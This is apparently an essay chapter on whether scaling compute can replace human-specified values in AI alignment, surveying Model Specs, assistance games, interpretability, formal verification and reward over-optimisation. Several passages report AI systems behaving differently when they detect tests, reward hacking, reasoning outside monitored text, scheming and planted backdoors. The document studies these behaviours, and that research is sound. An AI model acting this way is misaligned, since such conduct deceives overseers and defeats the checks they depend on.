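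The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues chose to describe the methods that had generalised surprisingly well, and their own attempt to train on cases like the test did not generalise as well. Lindsey described Anthropic's wider experience, which includes newer and more capable models. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour seems to extend it to more situations than examples alone do, but the incidents Lindsey describes show that developers cannot assume it will extend to every situation that matters.

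People may also become less important in designing the training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the test results to improve its method. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on a test that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results.

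This is close to Sutton's pattern, in which search replaces expertise about how to solve a problem. The agents benefited from fast feedback, and the researchers had limited time. But the experiment still relied on human judgment about what the problem was, because people had designed the benchmarks that defined deception and flattery. An agent that optimises such a benchmark depends on it as much as the CoastRunners program depended on the game's score, so the additional tests were important.

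### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

OpenAI has also moved away from detailed instructions in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI explained when it released an earlier version that it included default guidance on conversational style and formatting, such as the use of bullet points. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) began with three aims for the company: to empower users and developers, prevent serious harm, and protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage.

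On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values for the model. The descriptions below draw on Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

| Value | What OpenAI wants the model to do |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what matters to people and help them pursue it |
| Harm minimisation | Respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions |
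| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of |
| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
| Care | Consider the circumstances of those affected, follow social and professional norms, and do reliable work |

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also dropped most of the style rules and now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant". In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it made the change because, as models become more capable and their actions have larger consequences, they need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address.

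In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found no change in the red lines, the firmest limits on what the model may do, or in the basic *chain of command*, which determines whose instructions take priority. Only OpenAI can set rules at the top, or root, level, and no developer or user can override them. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, while guidelines are weaker defaults that context alone can override. For example, a user can change the model's tone by asking for blunt answers but cannot remove a red line.

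OpenAI did move one principle down this hierarchy. The instruction to control and communicate an action's side effects moved from the root level to the user level. In the other direction, a new section requires the model to support human oversight, including attempts to correct it or shut it down, and to report signs that it or its oversight has gone wrong. The model also must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

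Following a person's intent requires more than literal obedience, but OpenAI does not want the model to replace people's decisions with its own. If a user asks it to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision not to send it. The same limit applies to larger goals. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. The five values therefore guide how the model interprets and carries out what people want, within a fixed order of authority.

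Mowshowitz regards OpenAI's new version as similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. It still consists mainly of principles and rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue. OpenAI removed sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI was wrong to treat these qualities as matters of style.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about cases where the values conflict. If Anthropic's results apply to OpenAI's models, this could matter in training, because Claude improved most from careful reasoning about difficult choices. OpenAI has not yet shown that its values generalise better than the detailed guidance they replaced. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the new Spec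 and says it is exploring training methods to help them absorb the principles.

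## Human-designed structure in safety methods

Written principles leave their interpretation to the model. Some safety researchers build in more structure by specifying how people's actions reveal what they want, how a network stores information, or how the world around a program behaves. More compute improves some parts of these methods, while others stay as people wrote them.

### Assistance games

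A robot with the wrong reward function pursues the wrong goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a robot that is uncertain about its goal. In this setup, now called an *assistance game*, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the person teaches and the robot learns.

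In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. The reward is

θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Without a robot to teach, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, since one of each is worth only 1.00. A robot that expects this behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate becomes 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02, the person gains 4.1. When both have adapted to each other, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

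The designers of such a robot must supply a list of possible reward formulas, a starting probability for each, and a model of how people choose. A common model allows for mistakes by assuming that a person picks option A over option B with probability

σ(λ × (value of A − value of B))

Preference training uses the same function σ to turn reward differences into probabilities, and in effect sets λ to 1. If A is better by one point, the person picks it 50% of the time when λ is 0, 73% when λ is 1 and 99% when λ is 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied λ in a simulated navigation task and found that the robot learned best at a middle value. If λ is too low, the robot treats the person's actions as noise. If it is too high, the robot expects perfect behaviour, and many different rewards would produce the same perfect path.

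Researchers can now solve much larger assistance games. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used about ten or fewer possible reward settings, such as which kind of gemstone to collect. The paper's game, in which an assistant helps a person build houses in Minecraft, has about 10^400 possible goals. The assistant uses a search like AlphaZero's, with a network that predicts the person's actions and the reward.

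*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives algorithms that, over many rounds, approach at least 63% of the reward of the best joint strategy. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless two classes of computing problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. This limit applies to the worst case, and an assistant may do much better in practice. But even an assistant that solves its game perfectly can serve the person badly if the designers' model of human choice is wrong.

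### Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that no amount of observed behaviour can settle which model of human choice is right. A person's behaviour depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

Suppose Anna eats cake every evening, although there is always fruit on the table. One explanation is that she prefers cake and acts on that preference. Another is that she prefers fruit, for her health, but always gives in to temptation. Both predict cake every evening, so a robot that initially assigns them equal probability will still do so after observing a million evenings. But the robot should buy more cake if the first explanation is right, and put the cake away if the second is.

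Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as a scientist normally would, does not help infer Anna's values from her behaviour, although Goldblum and colleagues argued that a preference for simplicity can serve many domains. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Anna's behaviour is 10,000 bits long. A few more bits would be enough to add that she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what the program does, or that she wants nothing and acts purely on reflex. The true explanation must reproduce the same behaviour and also separate her values from her weaknesses, so it cannot be much shorter than these absurd explanations and is probably longer.

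Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake. For example, they might assume that if Anna regrets the cake every morning, eating it was an error. The no-free-lunch theorem likewise shows that a learner needs some bias, but for most learners, later data can reveal a bad bias. But if a robot wrongly assumes that Anna is rational, nothing she does will contradict that assumption.

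People infer one another's wishes all the time, and usually agree, because they share many assumptions about human weakness. A designer could try to write down a few of these assumptions, which would be far less work than listing everything people value. A robot in an assistance game can also ask questions, but the answers are more behaviour to interpret, and the robot needs some assumption about when people are sincere and know what they want. The proof therefore does not rule out inferring values, but doing so requires some human input that more data cannot replace.

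Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce that input in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They simulated people who moved around a small grid and had known biases, such as overconfidence or giving too much weight to the near future. A neural network learned how these simulated people planned. In one version, the researchers gave it the true rewards for some tasks, so that it could learn the biases there and use them to infer the rewards in other tasks. In the other, they gave it no rewards but started it with the assumption that people plan almost optimally.

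Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the network was a less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and this hurt the results more than learning the biases helped. Shah and colleagues recommended a middle course between learning everything and using what is already known about human biases. Larger networks should plan more accurately, which would remove much of the disadvantage they found. Both versions would still need a starting assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies.

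### Reading a network's internal activity

Researchers can also look inside an AI system to find out what it is pursuing. At each layer, a language model turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called an *activation*. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, and their methods differ in how much of this work they leave to training.

The most direct method looks for a concept that a person has chosen. Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 5) when it cheats on a task and (1, 1) when it does not. The difference, (2, 4), gives a direction for cheating. To score a new activation, the researcher multiplies its numbers by 2 and 4 and adds the results. The point halfway between the averages scores 16, so an activation of (3, 4), which scores 22, suggests cheating, and one of (1, 2), which scores 10, does not. This kind of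 detector is called a *probe*. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, and that take little enough computation to run while the model works.

Researchers can also subtract such a direction from the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how this made a safety test useful again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction for "this is an evaluation", the rate rose to about 8%. But the method works only for concepts that somebody has thought to look for.

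A *sparse autoencoder* removes that restriction by learning its own concepts. It is trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Researchers call these components features, although no person wrote a rule for them. People or other models then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. The human-designed prior is the assumption that an activation is a sum of a few meaningful parts.

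Methods based on this assumption have lost information that models use. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the best reconstructions then available made a language model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The lost information could include what a safety researcher needs.

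The names can also mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two components that both responded to the word "green" and seemed to mean the same thing. When a model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing one changed its answer to "red". Suppressing the other, which affected the numerical codes that web pages use for green, did not change the answer. In ten groups of similar-looking components, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to pick out the one that affected the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it averaged 0.457 when it saw only the text that activated each component. Its average improved to 0.355 when it also saw which later components each one influenced and which words each one promoted.

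Nick Cammarata of Goodfire thinks the field gave up on simpler explanations too early. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes this to the design of the early image model they studied and to their weak tools. With ordinary design improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. If this working hypothesis is right, the sparse autoencoder was a human-designed solution to a problem that better networks mostly do not have. Researchers would still have to explain how the neurons act together.

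The newest of these methods trains a model to describe activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model under study:

1. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The other copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
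3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and teaches the second to reconstruct more accurately.

The score is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect. The copies first learn from summaries of text that Claude wrote, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. Further training raises it to 0.6–0.8, with each doubling of the training adding about the same amount. The score doesn't measure whether the descriptions are readable, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code. The summaries, and a penalty for drifting from ordinary language, prevent this.

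The descriptions have led researchers to faults they might otherwise have missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. In a separate test, they replaced the rabbit in a description of the model's plan for a poem with a mouse, then turned the edited text back into an activation. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

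The descriptions also contain invented details. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across several neighbouring tokens. A person can catch errors about the text by reading it, but nobody can directly check a report that the model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could show only that such reports were more common in actual tests than in ordinary use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

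| Method | What people specify | What training determines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The concept and examples of it | How the network represents it | Misses concepts nobody chose |
| Sparse autoencoder | That activations are sums of a few components | The components | Loses information, and names can mislead |
| Natural language autoencoder | That descriptions use ordinary language | What the descriptions contain | Invents details |

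### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to explain networks completely, by breaking them into components and describing how these work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was working well enough to be the basis for monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models.

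More capable models also made the need more urgent. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. After AI systems attacked real computers, investigators also needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time. A year earlier, Nanda and colleagues explained that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress.

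The shift resembles the history of image recognition, in which people specified less and less about what the system should look for. But a wrong description of a model's thoughts may be harder to spot than a wrong label on a photograph. Lindsey cautions that the translation tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The probes also remain useful, because once a developer knows what to watch for, a simple detector takes little compute to run.

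### Guarantees from a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a three-part framework meant to give stronger evidence of safety than monitoring can. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

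Suppose a program controls an insulin pump, and the specification requires blood sugar to stay at or above 70. In the world model, each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by 50 and nothing else lowers it. If the program never gives enough insulin to bring the level below 100, a short proof shows that it is safe. But if a patient at 200 receives two units and then goes for a run that lowers blood sugar by another 40, the level falls to 60. This can happen even though the proof is valid, because the world model left out exercise.

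A world model broad enough for a general AI system would be an enormous human-designed prior, and Cyc shows how slowly people write such priors by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that people would not have to write all of it. AI systems could help to build the model, which could include probabilities and represent uncertainty, and the guarantee could be an upper limit on the chance of harm. Narrow systems would need only narrow models. All this would reduce the labour, but someone would still need to check that the model is accurate.

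### Proofs for 123 software libraries

For a long time, writing the proofs was a major obstacle. The verified core of the seL4 operating system has only about 8,700 lines of code, yet its proof took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude removed much of that obstacle. Working with the verification company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after Claude had fixed bugs in them.

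The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Such testing can't try every input, since there are 4.3 billion possible four-byte inputs alone. The proofs cover every input below 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to 239 test programs, each of which must exit normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

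OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Few organisations could pay people to write that much. As Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025), a language model's mistakes do little harm in this work because the proof checker catches them, as Lean does in mathematics.

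The properties were much easier to obtain than the proofs. People had already written the tests, and a program converted them into formal specifications. Almost every developer agrees that software should not crash, but a decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, and it would pass unless the test also checked the result. Claude did prove something stronger about the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, by showing that it follows the published standard for the format, but people had already written that standard too.

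The guarantee also depends on a world model, in this case a formal description of a RISC-V processor and parts of Linux. RISC-V is simpler to describe than the x86 processors in most servers and laptops. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof for a complete x86 program running under Linux, which Leip believes is the first published proof of its kind. Experts guided the AI models that helped produce it. World models of computers are therefore improving quickly, but computers, unlike patients or societies, were designed to follow exact rules.

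### Whether writing the right property scales

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they cite independent tests. In one, researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that keeps groups of servers in agreement. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the underlying algorithm. This description passed every formal check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the software.

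Another test used a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI system translated the step into Lean but added that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. The researchers found such silent changes in every specially trained translator they tested. The changes were worst in the systems that were best at translating true statements, so progress on ordinary translation had not eliminated them. Having another model check the work helps only partly. In a study of program specifications, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

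A more encouraging case comes from the cryptography company Succinct, which used Claude to verify one of its systems. An error in the specification made a theorem weaker than the company intended. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude proved the stronger version, although the weaker one would have been easier. The stronger version was in a human-written paper, so Claude could compare the specification with what people had intended. The company found most of the other problems only after building a tool to help people review the work.

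Defenders of formal guarantees can fairly reply that reviewing a specification is much less work than writing a proof. A team can read a few pages, test them on examples and correct them, while nobody could read 180 million lines. Review works best when the reviewers know what they want and the formal language can express it, as with memory errors or a file format. Manipulating a user and causing serious harm have no accepted formal definitions, so a verifier cannot yet check a proof that an AI system avoids them.

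## Whether the lesson carries over to values

Constitutions, models of human choice and formal specifications all depend on something people write down. Hand-written chess knowledge lost to learning, so hand-written values might be expected to lose too. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Systems that rely on detailed human knowledge stop improving, and general methods that use more compute overtake them.
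2. A written account of human values is knowledge of that kind.
3. A learning system gets closer to what people want as it uses more compute.
4. Developers should therefore leave values to scaled learning and stop specifying them.

The history of games, speech and vision mostly supports the premise that learning at scale beats built-in human knowledge, provided that knowledge is detailed. Learned methods replaced handwritten chess evaluations and SIFT's hand-designed image features, while broad assumptions such as convolution often survived. It is harder to say whether values resemble chess knowledge and whether more compute gives a system the right goals.

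### Arguments that it does

A moral theory written as code is the closest parallel to a hand-written chess evaluation. Suppose a program scores each action by its effect on everyone's welfare, minus 5 points for a broken promise. Taking an injured stranger to hospital is worth 50 points, so the program rightly breaks a lunch appointment to do it. But it also breaks a promise to a dying friend whenever doing so would gain 6 points of welfare elsewhere. The designer can raise the penalty or add exceptions, but each exception may need exceptions of its own.

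Language models handle many such cases without a theory, because they have learned from human writing how people judge them. More capable models also handle them better. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a rank correlation of 0.82 between chat models' general capability and their scores on ETHICS, a test of whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations. If the purpose of a moral theory is to predict what people would judge right, a hand-coded theory will probably stop improving and do worse than a learned model.

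But people also use moral theories to correct their judgments. A model trained only on European writing from 1700 would have learned that many authors accepted slavery, and getting better at predicting them would not have made it object to slavery. A plateau would also be hard to detect. Stockfish's developers could play thousands of games between the old evaluation and the new one, whereas comparing two moral theories requires a judge, whose own values affect the result.

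Roger Dearnaley's 2024 essay, *A Bitter Lesson Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, proposes using training data to teach values to AI that matches or far exceeds human ability. Language models learn to imitate people, including their selfishness and deceit. Later training makes bad behaviour less likely but leaves the model capable of it, so a suitable prompt can bring it back. Dearnaley would instead train the model from the start on artificial text that always shows AIs behaving well.

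In the simplest version, every character in the text cares most about humanity's well-being. Dearnaley concedes that this would fail, because the model would never have encountered a realistic human and might misunderstand or reject real ones. In the revised version, humans behave as they really do, while AIs always act for humanity's benefit. Markers separate the two kinds of text, an AI narrator comments on human wrongdoing, and developers restrict the finished model to the AI's role.

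AI systems could help with most of the writing, so the method could scale with compute. Anthropic's results with documents and stories about well-behaved AIs give the idea some support, although those models had first learned from ordinary human text. Somebody would still have to decide how an ideal AI acts in each scene, so the plan still requires specifying values, but through examples.

Jesse Hoogland's *The Sweet Lesson* (2025) draws the more limited conclusion that safety methods should work better as they get more compute. One example is debate, in which AI assistants argue against each other and a longer argument should make a judge more confident that honesty is winning. Another is a contest between a team that attacks a safety system and a team that defends it, which should give a better estimate of a scheming model's chance of success the longer it runs. Hoogland adds the condition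 that the result a method would reach with unlimited compute must itself be safe.

The researcher Stephen McAleer thinks the need will grow as developers spend more compute on reinforcement learning. *High-Compute Alignment & Control* (Brown, 2025) presents his view that simpler models cannot adequately monitor an advanced one, which could behave well only when it suits its purposes. His remedies include training powerful agents against each other, one to deceive and the other to detect deception, so that the detector improves along with the deceiver.

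### Knowing values and acting on them

Training can correct a model's false beliefs because they cause wrong predictions. A model that misunderstands how infections spread, for example, will make wrong predictions about hospitals, travel and vaccines, and training on any of these subjects can expose the mistake. But an unwanted preference need not cause any wrong predictions. A con artist has to understand a victim's values as well as a friend does, but need not care about them. Scale may therefore give a model excellent knowledge of human values without making it act on them. Dearnaley accepts this, and says that an AI must care about human values more than about itself.

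Skills also support one another in a way that values may not. Better reasoning helps in both physics and economics, so a model trained to improve at one tends to improve at the other. But a model that has learned half of what people value does not get better at physics by learning the rest.

A defender of scaling can reply that developers decide what training rewards. If half of the training examples test how a model treats people, training will penalize cruelty as much as false beliefs. Developers can also give finer feedback as the model improves. If a model has learned never to lie, further corrections can teach it that it may lie to hide someone from a murderer.

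This reply works as far as people can judge the behaviour. In every case the trainers examine, a model that helps people because it cares about them earns the same reward as one that helps because it expects to be checked. The two may behave differently once nobody is checking. An engineer's false belief about steel will be exposed when the bridge sags, but a model that acts on an unwanted preference may satisfy it without any failure that exposes the preference.

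In the historical cases, more compute brought systems closer to what people wanted because people already accepted the score as a measure of success. Good behaviour has no accepted score, so developers optimise substitutes, which can reward the wrong behaviour, as the CoastRunners score did.

### Reward over-optimisation

A system that searches hard for high scores from a reward model also finds answers that the reward model overrates. The answers improve for a while and then get worse, even as their scores keep rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

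Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and scored them with the large one, treating its score as the true reward.

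In *best-of-n selection*, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The average true reward, measured from the original model's average, follows

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the distance from the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the selection has changed the probabilities of different answers, and for best-of-n it follows from

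d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly distance reduces it. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The table gives an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True reward (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
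| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers takes about 400 times as much computation as choosing from 147 and loses a third of the gain, and choosing from 24 million loses all of it.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d). They attribute the eventual decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

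Whether compute helps depends on where developers use it. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised against further before the true reward fell, and training on more comparisons also raised the true reward. A commenter on *The Sweet Lesson* cites the result on model size as evidence that training on human feedback can improve with compute. Of the two models tested for writing answers, the larger started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

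*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-weight model standing in for people. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then let each choose from up to 8,192 answers. The highest true reward grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that law, the first half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons takes 17 times as many comparisons, and the second half takes another 29 times as many. A third gain of the same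 size would take another 49 times as many, or nearly 15 million comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, but growth in proportion to the number of comparisons, or to its square root, fitted much worse.

Aouad and colleagues also prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that the number of comparisons limits how much optimisation can achieve. A developer with a hundred times the compute but no new comparisons soon reaches that limit. AI systems can supply more comparisons, but the goal then includes their errors.

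These experiments probably understate the problem in one respect. They used the large reward model as the true reward, so they do not capture the difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas may fail for models that can.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

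If more compute brought models closer to what people want, safety scores should rise with capability. Ren and colleagues tested this on 26 chat models. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models. They compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test. In the table, a positive correlation means more capable models tend to score as safer on that test.

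| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around its safety training | −0.31 |
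| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Does not fall back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids causing harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Comparing scores with training compute gave similar results for most of these tests. Scores on about half of the safety tests in the study mostly tracked capability, which would let a company present a larger model as a safer one. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

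Scores on tests of moral knowledge and accuracy rise with capability, while scores on most tests of behaviour do not. We would expect this if models learn more about values as they scale without becoming more likely to act on them. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and behaviour but warn against relying on it without measuring how each test correlates with capability. The negative correlation for weapons knowledge is almost automatic, because a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology.

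Comparing different companies' models mixes the effects of scale with those of safety training. For example, preference training might teach larger models to flatter. But it cannot fully explain the trend in sycophancy, because models without such training showed almost the same trend, with a correlation of −0.66.

Newer tests mostly show that greater capability does not bring better behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated what a model believes from what it says under pressure, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety.

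*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on knowledge did better at completing customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers extended that comparison from 21 models to 40, so the apparent harm from capability may partly reflect which models they tested first. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety by developer, which suggests that developers' choices matter.

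A single safety score is weak evidence of how scale affects safety in general, because tests of the same safety concept often rank models quite differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, after running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. BBQ accuracy, often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model, produced a ranking closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

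A more direct approach is to measure how the compute needed to correct a problem changes with model size. Canale (2026) did this in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* for models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights from one family, using the same training recipe at every size. If the compute needed grows as N^a, where N is the number of weights, and a is below 1, the correction takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to N.

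| Problem corrected | Exponent | Compute needed for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 3 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 7.8 times |

Canale treats the sycophancy result as undetermined, because it is too uncertain to rule out an exponent of 1. The other two results favour scale, but the curves grew steeper among the larger models, and the models only had to choose between two answers. Canale also proves that if the resources needed for a problem's components grow at different rates, measurements on small models underestimate how fast the total grows in large ones.

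### Learning values, using compute and specifying goals

The argument from the bitter lesson runs together three pieces of advice that have different support.

Good evidence supports learning values instead of coding them by hand when the values are detailed. Hand-written rewards and moral formulas fail as hand-written chess knowledge did, and models learn to recognise moral considerations better than anyone could spell them out. Learning still needs some human assumptions, because behaviour alone is not enough to determine what people value.

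It also makes sense to choose safety methods that use compute, on Hoogland's condition that more compute leads to a safe result. Best-of-n selection meets this condition only up to a peak, beyond which a longer search does damage. A larger reward model moves the peak further out. To know whether they have passed it, developers need a check that is independent of the score they are optimising.

The record does not support the advice to stop specifying goals, because all the winning systems had specified goals. Even AlphaGo Zero was given the rules that decide who wins. An experiment by Canale shows how much it can help to specify exactly what is unwanted. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden bad behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, in models of five sizes. Training that targeted the known trigger removed the backdoor within 128 to 256 examples. General safety training without that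 information failed at four of the five sizes.
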